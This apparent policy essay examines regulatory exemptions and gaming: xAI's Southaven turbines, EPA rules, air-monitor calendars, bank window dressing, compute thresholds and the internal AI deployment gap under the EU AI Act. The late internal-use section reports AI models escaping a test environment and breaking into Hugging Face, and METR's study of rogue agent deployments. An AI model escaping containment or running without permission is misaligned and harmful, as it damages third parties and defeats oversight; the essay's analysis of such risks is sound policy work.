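
In 2025 xAI began work on a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. That July, the state's Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it didn't need a permit because the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

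The first reason relies heavily on the turbines being on trailers. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' figures, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told DeSoto County News that the exception for mobile turbines normally covers much smaller machines, such as a backup diesel engine towed behind a car.

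The second reason depends on counting each turbine separately. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* reported that, according to the NAACP's complaint, xAI began installing and operating turbines on 1 August 2025. Our Tupelo found in court documents that the company plans to use them until it finishes a permanent power plant early in 2027. The site would therefore run on "temporary" power for about 18 months. A turbine that started on the first day would reach its 12-month limit in August 2026. On the state's own reasoning, it would have to leave by then, and other turbines would have to supply the power through the winter.

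That timetable gives operators a reason to rotate engines, but it is not evidence that xAI did so. Rotation would not have helped under the federal definition, which adds a replacement engine's time to that of the engine it replaced. Mississippi has since set dates for retiring the temporary turbines.

Mississippi approved an air permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site on 10 March 2026, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. By then, the exemption had let xAI run the first temporary turbines for about seven months. The state's Permit Board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

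### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave xAI formal notice in February 2026 and sued in April under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens go to court over violations. The complaint covers 27 turbines that xAI installed between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

The plaintiffs say these turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about 17 times the 100-ton threshold that usually makes a plant a major source. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the case page of another legal group representing the NAACP, also lists potential emissions of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. According to the page, the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away. Actual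 emissions may be much lower than these figures, as with the factories near the 100-ton line.

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, order better pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, or about 0.2% of the $20 billion that Mississippi's governor says xAI is investing in the state's data centres. The court could count several violations, which would raise the total considerably. But a company that cared only about money might well risk a $45 million penalty to get a data centre running months earlier.

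xAI kept adding turbines. It began with 18 in the summer of 2025, and the number had reached 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In between, the state regulator counted 46 in May, including 19 that the company had installed since late March, as Gizmodo reported. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* counted 59, and News From The States has reported 69. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to shut the turbines down while the case goes on.

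### The case for xAI and the state

xAI has a reasonable answer to the charge that it simply ignored the law. Its regulator told it in July 2025 that it needed no permit, and it installed the first turbines in August. It also applied openly for a permit for the permanent plant. In a July 2026 filing summarised in MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argued that the NAACP was trying to interfere with the decisions of the agencies that Congress had put in charge of the Clean Air Act. If a business can't rely on what those agencies tell it, planning becomes very difficult. xAI also argued that the NAACP had no right to bring the case and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional.

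Governor Tate Reeves defended the project, writing that it would create thousands of jobs. The federal government emphasised national security. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it permanently. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer supported the request, and in July the head of the EPA did too, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). xAI later told a federal appeals court that the American military relied on its AI model, Grok, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

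Jobs and military needs have little bearing on whether the existing exemption covers a 90-tonne turbine, though they may be good reasons for a government to grant a new one. xAI's reliance on the regulator is a better argument, but it mostly affects how much blame the company deserves. Under the Clean Air Act, courts must consider both a company's good-faith efforts to comply and how much it gained by not complying when they set penalties.

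### Judge Brown's two rulings

On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026).

On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's state implementation plan, that the NAACP had the right to sue, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but found that this view did not bind the court.

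The plaintiffs' brief, published by Earthjustice, explains why a federal judge can overrule a state agency on the meaning of the state's own rules. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air quality standards, which must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once EPA approves the plan, it becomes enforceable as federal law. Mississippi's plan adopts the federal rules on mobile sources, and Brown wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under those rules. A state agency can decide not to enforce the plan, but its letter can't change what the plan requires.

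The ruling doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law or lawfully avoided needing a permit. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove its facts, and a higher court could disagree with Brown about the exemption. But xAI has lost its most important argument, because without the "mobile" label it has to explain why a plant of this size needed no permit. If Brown's reading stands, the exemption never applied to xAI's plant, even though the state accepted that it did.

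### EPA's two-year limit

While the dispute in Southaven grew, EPA wrote its own definition of a temporary turbine into its new source performance standards, the national pollution limits that apply directly to new equipment. *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA's fact sheet on the version completed on 9 January, describes a new category for turbines in temporary use. The category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate very roughly 85 megawatts. The Southaven turbines, at about 18 megawatts each, are well below this limit.

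A turbine can stay in the category for up to 24 months. The limit stops an operator from calling a plant temporary year after year, but it is twice as long as the 12-month nonroad limit. A plan to run turbines from August 2025 to early 2027 would exceed the nonroad limit but not the 24-month one.

Under EPA's rule, a turbine that stays in place for longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for its entire stay, including the first two years. Medium-sized turbines built since December 2024 that run at more than 45% of capacity normally have to keep nitrogen oxides in their exhaust to 15 parts per million, while temporary ones may emit 25. If an operator ran such a turbine at 25 parts per million and kept it for 25 months, it would have broken the stricter limit for all 25 months, not just the last one. At the maximum daily penalty in the NAACP's case, one violation could then bring a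 penalty of about $95 million, compared with about $3.7 million if only the last month counted.

This clause prevents an operator from treating the first two years as exempt from the ordinary standards and negotiating afterwards. It also creates a sharp threshold at 24 months, so operators will very likely remove many temporary turbines in month 23. An operator whose permanent plant might be late has a good reason to meet the ordinary standards from the start.

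A correction that EPA signed on 13 July 2026 makes that choice explicit. The January text could be read as placing every qualifying turbine in the temporary category. EPA's corrected *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) says that owners "may elect" temporary status as an alternative to the ordinary limits and paperwork. EPA had also accidentally left the emission limits for temporary turbines out of a table in the older standards, and the correction restored them.

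EPA also barred operators from swapping one temporary turbine for another to extend temporary status beyond 24 months, which Mississippi's turbine-by-turbine reasoning would have allowed. Temporary turbines may still stand in for permanent generators that are offline, for example during maintenance, which is the kind of stopgap use the category is meant for.

Growth could be harder to police, because the operator of a data centre that keeps expanding can say that each new turbine serves new demand and replaces nothing. Inspectors would then have to work out which turbine powers what, which would not be easy at a site that went from 18 turbines to 57 in about a year.

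| | Mississippi's view (July 2025) | Federal nonroad-engine definition | EPA's temporary category (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 12 months | 12 consecutive months | 24 months |
| Replacement turbines | State counted each turbine separately | Time adds up at the location | Cannot extend temporary status |
| If the operator plans to stay longer | Not temporary | Stationary from the first day | Ordinary standards apply to the whole stay |
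| Operator's main duties in the meantime | No air permit | No stationary-source permit | Emission limit of 25 parts per million, with proof kept on site |

### What operators get in return

In exchange for these conditions, EPA greatly reduces the paperwork and doesn't require owners to test temporary turbines every year. Owners keep documents on site showing that the manufacturer certified the turbine at 25 parts per million and, for turbines more than five years old, the results of a performance test from the past five years. EPA argues that ordinary permitting can take longer than the temporary power is needed. That is a fair point for a town whose power station has just flooded, but less persuasive for a company that has known for a year or more how much electricity its data centre will use.

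How much temporary status loosens a turbine's emission limit depends on how heavily the turbine runs. A medium-sized turbine that runs at less than 45% of its capacity may emit 25 parts per million even without that status, so its owner avoids only paperwork. For a turbine that powers a data centre around the clock, temporary status raises the limit by two-thirds. EPA expects the whole rule to cut nitrogen oxides nationwide by no more than 296 tons a year by 2032. The 27 turbines at the one site in the NAACP's complaint could emit almost six times that amount.

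The new category also doesn't settle the lawsuit, because the performance standards limit turbine emissions, while the NAACP's case is mainly about the permits a company needs before it builds and runs a major source of pollution. The NAACP argues that the rule helps its case because it treats temporary turbines as stationary sources that need permits.

EPA still exempts a portable turbine from the stationary standards if it regulates the turbine as a nonroad engine under the mobile-source part of the Clean Air Act. Putting a turbine on a trailer is not enough to qualify. But if EPA wrote lenient mobile-source standards for large turbines, operators could lawfully use the nonroad label that xAI has been trying to use.

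### How much of this carries over to AI rules

The Southaven dispute concerns xAI's electricity supply, not how the company trains, tests or releases its models, so a judgment against it would not be evidence that it breaks AI laws. The dispute does show that one frontier developer was willing to build under a generous reading of an exemption when doing so could save a lot of time.

The motive was also unusually strong, because without the turbines a very expensive data centre might have stood partly idle for months. The duties in current AI laws seldom delay a project for long, so a company that uses an exemption to save seven months on a power plant will not necessarily rearrange its model releases to avoid writing a report.

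None of the four AI laws in the earlier table starts a duty after a fixed period of operation, so they have no direct equivalent of the 364-day line. The closest parallel to a temporary turbine is a model that a company keeps in testing or internal use before release. Laws that exempt this stage generally don't limit how long it can last, so the company can stay exempt without having to restart a time limit.

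Mississippi's letter is the part of the story most relevant to AI because, like the European Commission's guidelines on internal use, it is a regulator's reading of a disputed exemption and does not bind the courts. An AI company that relies on a favourable reading takes the same risk that xAI took in July 2025.

In Mississippi, though, a private group could challenge the interpretation, and it got a ruling even after the state had accepted the label and the federal government had tried to end the case. Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. If that office read an exemption too broadly, probably no one else could bring the question before a judge.

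## Rules that measure on known dates, and short training runs

Under a time limit such as Mississippi's 12 months, every day at least counts. Many other rules depend on what a regulator measures on particular dates, and a firm that knows the dates can comply on those days and go back to its usual practice afterwards.

Suppose a council measures the noise outside a nightclub on the first Saturday of every month. The club opens 100 nights a year and loses $500 in sales each night it turns the music down. Turning it down only on the 12 measured nights costs $6,000 and produces the same readings as turning it down all year, which would cost $50,000. If the council instead chose 12 nights at random and kept them secret, a club that picked 12 quiet nights would match only one or two of them in an average year. To be sure of quiet readings, it would have to turn the music down every night.

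This behaviour is also hard to catch, because the council's records show a quiet club. Someone has to listen on nights when the council isn't measuring to notice the difference.

### Air monitors that sampled one day in six

The Clean Air Act requires US counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Many monitors draw air through a filter, which someone must collect and take to a laboratory. This is expensive, so EPA has let many sites sample only once every six days. EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it sampled daily. EPA publishes the calendar of sampling days before each year begins.

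*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses readings from a NASA satellite that passes over the United States each morning and measures how much sunlight particles in the air block. Zou compared readings from 2001 to 2013 near 1,193 of the sites that monitor the air one day in six. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and averaged 1.6% higher than on the monitored day, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

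Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou also looked for it in places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar:

- Around sites that sampled every day, pollution was no lower on the one-in-six calendar days than on other days.
- More than 800 sites measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, but no legal limit applied to their readings. Zou found no gap there either.
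- At 490 sites that closed, the gap had been about 2.1% while the monitors worked, and it disappeared after they shut down.

Sites that sampled every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling the sampling frequency therefore seems to remove most of the problem, although Zou did detect a response around sites on this schedule that were far from any daily monitor.

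The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. There was almost no gap when recent air had been clean, so people seem to have responded mainly when their county risked exceeding the limit.

The effect on the official record is easy to work out. If unmonitored days are dirtier than monitored ones by a fraction g, the true average is 1 + 5g/6 times the recorded one. A gap of 1.6% means that the monitors understate pollution by about 1.3%, and a gap of 7% means about 5.8%. A county that recorded 14.5 micrograms over such a month would really have had about 15.3, which is above the limit. (This assumes that a percentage change in the satellite reading matches the same percentage change at ground level, which is only roughly true.)

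### Who changed their behaviour

Factories emit much of the pollution, but EPA judges the county as a whole. Factories in a county that fails face stricter permits, and the area can lose federal highway money. Local officials see last month's readings, which factories usually don't, so Zou suspected that local governments helped coordinate the response.

Agencies can issue air-quality advisories, which are public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou collected 6,232 advisories from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The chance on any given day was only about 1%, so the increase amounts to roughly 100 advisories over the decade.

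An honest warning system would have little reason to follow the monitoring calendar, since the air is just as bad for people's lungs on the other days. But 100 advisories could not have produced a gap around more than a thousand sites for 13 years, so industry must have contributed too. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have many jobs in wood products. Wood plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so a manager can fairly easily cut output for a day. Coal power plants often run around the clock, which makes a one-day cut very costly.

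After monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they had sampled and changed little on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more on the other days, though a small increase spread over five days would be hard to detect. The gaming may therefore have made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. The harm came from the misleading record, which could let a county avoid the stricter controls that its air on the other five days warranted.

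### Banks at the end of the quarter

Bank regulators also watch for this behaviour, which they call *window dressing*. One of their main safety measures is the leverage ratio, roughly a bank's capital divided by its total assets. A bank with $40 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 4%. If it sells $100 billion of bonds just before the reporting date and repays the loans that financed them, the ratio rises to 4.4%. The bank can buy the bonds back a few days later.

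Repurchase agreements, or *repos*, make this easy. In a repo, a bank borrows cash, often overnight, by selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back at a slightly higher price. Because the loans are so short, a bank can stop borrowing for a few days without breaking any contract.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015), published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014. The records cover the US "tri-party" repo market, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Before each quarter-end, banks based outside the United States cut their borrowing in this market by an average of $170 billion, about 10% of the market, and most of it came back soon after the quarter ended. By comparison, the market shrank by only $76 billion in the turmoil of 2008.

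American banks borrowed in the same market and showed no comparable dip. They had to report their average position over the quarter as well as their position on the last day, while the foreign banks reported only the last day. With about 62 trading days in a quarter, a bank that cuts $100 billion for four days lowers its quarter-end figure by the full $100 billion but its average by only about $6.5 billion. To lower its average by $100 billion, it would have to stay smaller for the whole quarter, which is what the regulator wanted.

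Munyan's data suggest that the borrowers caused the dip. The lenders, money market funds, might have cut back because they also have to pay out cash to their own investors at certain times of year, but before September 2013 they were left with about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they could not invest. Foreign banks that had been more heavily indebted in the previous quarter also cut their borrowing more.

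Munyan accepts that some other differences between American and foreign banks may matter, but the same pattern appears in other comparisons. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a working paper for the Basel Committee, cites research which found that EU banks, which could use quarter-end positions, withdrew from repo markets much more than banks in countries that required daily averages. The international rules brought in after the financial crisis left this difference in reporting rules in place. According to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter‑End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported their leverage as it stood on the last day of the quarter, while American and British banks mostly reported averages.

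The foreign banks' behaviour looks like avoidance rather than evasion. Munyan contrasts it with that of Lehman Brothers, which hid its leverage in 2008 by recording repos as outright sales even though it had promised to buy the assets back. Munyan found no such promise among the foreign banks, which seem to have actually sold their bonds and then bought them again. Their quarter-end accounts were accurate for that day but misleading about the rest of the quarter.

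### Year-end scores for the largest banks

The largest international banks have another reason to shrink once a year. Regulators score each of them on how much its failure would damage the world's financial system. The score combines 13 indicators, such as derivatives and repos, and regulators sort the banks into buckets by score. Moving up a bucket raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5% and 1% of its risk-weighted assets, so each boundary is a notch like those in the earlier section on size. The score uses year-end data, so a bank near a boundary needs to shrink only briefly to stay in the lower bucket.

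Naylor and colleagues tested whether the scores cause banks to shrink. Using data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022, they compared banks near a boundary with banks further away, before and after the system took effect in 2016. The two groups had behaved much alike before 2016. Afterwards, banks near a boundary cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others.

They estimate that the scoring system caused about €30 trillion of the year-end fall in derivatives, which is half of the fall and about 5% of the world total. These amounts are *notional*, meaning the face value on which the two sides calculate their payments, so the money at risk is far smaller. Banks found this kind of derivative worth adjusting even though it counts for less than 7% of their score.

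The adjustments can change which banks face the strictest rules. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, found that the largest EU banks shrink enough at year-end to lower their extra capital requirement or stay off the list. Naylor and colleagues cite a later estimate that up to 13 banks had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 as a result, and that three avoided the list. Because the scores are relative, a bank that doesn't shrink can look more important than it is when its rivals do.

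In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a paper from Germany's central bank, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that the banks on the list cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year. The effect was strongest near the boundaries and among banks with high surcharges.

Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee in 2024 that its proposals did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. They are right that year-end is difficult to study, because clients trade less over the holidays and many other rules and levies use the same date. But the holiday slowdown also happened before 2016, and it affects banks whether or not they are near a boundary. The objection is stronger for repos, where Naylor and colleagues found the same tendency but with much weaker statistical support.

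### What averaging changes

Regulators have moved slowly towards averages. In 2019 the Basel Committee asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions next to their quarter-end figures, but the scoring system for the largest banks still used figures from a single date. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would change how the United States calculates these banks' extra capital requirement. It would use average values for some indicators that are now measured on one date each year, and would make the steps between requirements smaller.

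EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was preparing to finalise the rule. The Basel Committee had already published final amendments on window dressing in October, as the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) announced.

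How often to measure is still contentious. In a joint response to the Fed's proposal, ISDA, SIFMA and IIF asked the Fed to average derivatives from monthly values instead of daily ones. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other. Between cancellations, the notional total rises without much change in the risk, so daily averages would overstate the risk. The complaint is reasonable, but if the monthly values came from known dates, a bank could shrink its total on those 12 days a year and get the full benefit. That would be harder than shrinking it on one day, but far easier than doing so on 250.

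### A short training run has the same compute total

A bank's assets can fall below a threshold on 31 December and rise above it again on 2 January. Timing cannot bring a model back below a compute threshold in this way, because training compute is a running total. Once a developer has used 10^26 operations on a model, the total will be at least that high on every later date, whether the training took three days or three years.

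A short run can still finish before anyone outside the company knows about it. The time a run takes is:

total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

A chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second might average 4 × 10^14 in a real training run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips. With 100,000 such chips, a developer performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a million chips, reaching that total takes about three days.

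| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 (EU threshold) | Time to reach 10^26 (state threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Any developer with more than about 32,000 of these chips could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two quarterly reports. Real projects take longer than the table suggests because hardware fails, engineers try out ideas on small models first, and more training usually follows the main run (the laws have ways of adding these stages together). Faster chips would shorten them.

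Outsiders may well know that the chips exist, since a building that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. They are much less likely to know what the chips are used for in a given week.

Whether the secrecy matters depends on what a regulator could have done with earlier notice. Officials who hear about a run while it is going on can ask how the company protects the model from theft, or what it plans to do if the model turns out more capable than expected. If they hear afterwards, the model already exists and engineers may be using it. But none of the four laws in the earlier table requires a developer to get approval before a training run, so late notice does the public less harm under these laws than it would under a licensing system.

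### Notification and reporting dates in AI rules

Of current laws, the EU's notification duty comes closest to requiring advance notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 operations, or after learning that it will. If only passing the threshold counted, a developer with 100,000 chips could finish a three-day run just above it and lawfully notify the Commission about two weeks after the run ended.

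The words about learning in advance close most of that gap, because a company normally budgets for a run of this size long before it begins. A developer that decided on a run 60 days ahead would have to notify the Commission at least 46 days before it began. A company could still delay notice by keeping two plans open, one above the threshold and one below, and choosing between them in the last week. The duty then depends on what the company intended, as with the turbine operator who "will remain" on a site, and outsiders would need the company's internal documents to prove that intent.

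The United States came close to requiring quarterly reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations. Reports would have covered runs during the quarter and runs planned for the next six months, so a three-day run would normally have appeared in a report before it started. A company could have left a run unreported until after it ended only by deciding on it after one filing and finishing it before the next, and the next report would still have covered it. A rule limited to runs in progress on the filing date would have missed most short runs.

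The Commerce proposal would also have required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of the chips in the example. Hardware is useful to ask about because it stays in place after a short run ends. The proposal rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

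The state laws don't require advance notice of individual training runs. Most of their deadlines depend on events, such as the release of a model or the discovery of a safety incident, so a company cannot avoid them through timing. California requires summaries of risk from internal use every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover the company's risk assessments, not just the models running on the filing date, so a run that falls between two summaries is not excluded from the next one.

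Revenue is easier to move between years, because the states' $500 million test covers a single calendar year. A developer heading for $505 million could delay a $10 million sale from December to January, finish the year at $495 million and put off the fuller duties for a year. The $10 million then counts towards the next year, which makes the delay harder to repeat, and a fast-growing company would probably gain one year at most.

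The yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could be more like Zou's air monitors, because a developer can tighten access to its models for a week more easily than it can change a compute total. If auditors test the safeguards on a day agreed in advance, they will learn only how the safeguards worked that day. Reading access logs for the whole year would give them a record more like a bank's daily average.

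### Has any developer timed a run?

There appears to be no public case of an AI developer timing a training run around a report. The motive is weak, since timing a run would at most delay what officials learn and would not remove the duty to report. A company might want the delay to keep its plans from competitors, but that is a general reason for secrecy and gives little reason to avoid any particular filing date.

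It would also be very hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer had timed its runs to avoid quarter-ends. A 29-day run that starts on a random day has about a 68% chance of missing every quarter-end, and a three-day run has about a 97% chance. Five 29-day runs with random start dates would all miss quarter-ends about 15% of the time. Zou could detect a 1.6% gap because a satellite had passed over more than a thousand sites for 13 years. Outsiders have no comparable record of when training runs start and stop.

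## Models used only inside the company

A developer can start using a model as soon as its training run ends, without offering it to anyone outside the company. According to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. A law that applied only from the day of sale would not have covered that period.

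Rules tied to sale work well for most products. A toaster can't start a fire in a customer's kitchen while it is still in the factory, and it earns the manufacturer nothing until it leaves. But an AI model can be valuable to its developer before any customer sees it, for example by helping the company train a better successor faster.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that AI laws rest on two assumptions taken from product regulation, that a company finishes developing a product before using it and that the risks come from use outside the company. They give several reasons why internal use can be riskier. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. And only employees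 can see when an internal model misbehaves, while users and journalists can notice problems with a public one.

### How far laboratories rely on unreleased models

The leading laboratories now routinely use their models before release. Anthropic gave its staff several early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training the model, and use grew steadily. Pistillo found that Anthropic also made substantial internal use of Opus 4.7 before release, and that OpenAI appears to have done the same with a near-final GPT-5.5.

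The public usually doesn't wait long for a model as capable as the internal one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that these were on average about two months ahead of the best public models.

AI does much of the work at these companies. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper note. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

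The most detailed outside study covers Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) says the comparison was with a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

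The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

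If the estimate is even roughly right, a short lead matters more than it used to. When progress is twice as fast, a two-month lead equals four months at the old pace.

### Harm without customers

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model". A law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered that model at the time of the break-in.

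METR had already studied a related danger it calls a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them robust against serious countermeasures. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

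Finance has an older example of private activity that hurt outsiders. Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Large American investment advisers normally have to register with the SEC, which can then inspect them. When Congress tightened these rules in 2010, it exempted *family offices* such as Archegos, firms that manage only one family's money, because they have no outside clients to protect.

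Archegos made most of its bets through swaps. A bank would buy shares and pay Archegos any gains, while Archegos covered any losses and put up only part of the price as security. The banks owned the shares, so public ownership records didn't show Archegos's name, and each bank could see only its own part of the total. By March 2021, according to US prosecutors, Archegos had about $35 billion of capital behind $160 billion of positions. A fall of about 22% would wipe out that capital and leave the banks to bear any further loss. That month several of its largest holdings fell sharply and Archegos could not pay. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse.

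A rule that applies to a model only once it is released is based on the idea that the model can hurt only the people who use it. The exemption for families investing their own money had a similar basis, that they could hurt only themselves.

The comparison fails in some important ways. Archegos's banks chose to deal with it and could have demanded more collateral, while Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. Registration might not have saved the banks. It doesn't cap borrowing, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of defrauding them, which is a crime whether or not a firm is exempt from registration. The banks' losses also came to light within days. If a model with a hidden flaw helps to train its successor, the successor could inherit the flaw, and the company might take much longer to notice.

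### "Placing on the market" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that people need to use it. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place either one on the EU market. It also covers companies "putting into service" a system, but does not mention putting general-purpose models into service.

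- *Placing on the market* means supplying a model or system for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)).
- *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a customer for first use or "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)).

A developer that gives its Dublin engineers an in-house coding assistant seems to have put a system into service under the Act. That alone changes little, because the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, that doesn't include ordinary software engineering. The duties that matter for frontier AI, such as assessing systemic risk, apply to the general-purpose model inside the assistant, and whether they apply here depends on whether that model counts as being on the market.

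Recital 97 of the EU AI Act can be used to argue both for and against covering models used only inside the company. Under one sentence, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The next sentence excludes, "in any case", a model that the developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

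Apollo Research relies mainly on the first sentence. A model can't do much research without tools, computing power and permission to run code. Serious internal use therefore nearly always means building the model into a system, which brings the model under the Act. Kwon and Casper accept this argument. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal tools but miss its most capable ones. In a September 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, Andrš also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

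There are good reasons to doubt this reading. "Placing on the market" is an odd description of a model that never leaves the company, and Pistillo concedes that stretching the phrase to cover internal use would erase most of the difference between the two triggers. The legislators may have deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models. A recital can help a court interpret the Act's articles, but it can't override them. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

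If courts accept the recital, much will depend on how they interpret "essential". A model that drafts the minutes of staff meetings is plainly not essential to anything the company sells, while one that screens the company's public chatbot for misuse probably is. A model that helps build the next commercial model is harder to classify, because the developer could say that its engineers would have built the successor without it, only later.

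METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2, and six months of progress at the current pace would take ten months. Some of that help comes from models that Anthropic has already released, so its unreleased models save less than four months. But the best public models are only about two months behind the best internal ones, so a delay of that size could still make a product not worth selling. The Commission would therefore have a fairly strong case that an unreleased model that saves this much time is essential. Its case would be much weaker for a model that a company uses only for experiments whose results never reach a product.

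A developer whose engineers all work in California has put nothing into service "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, so sending AI-written code to a colleague in Dublin might be enough. But this provision also refers only to systems, so whether it covers the model would again be open to dispute.

### Internal use in the American state laws

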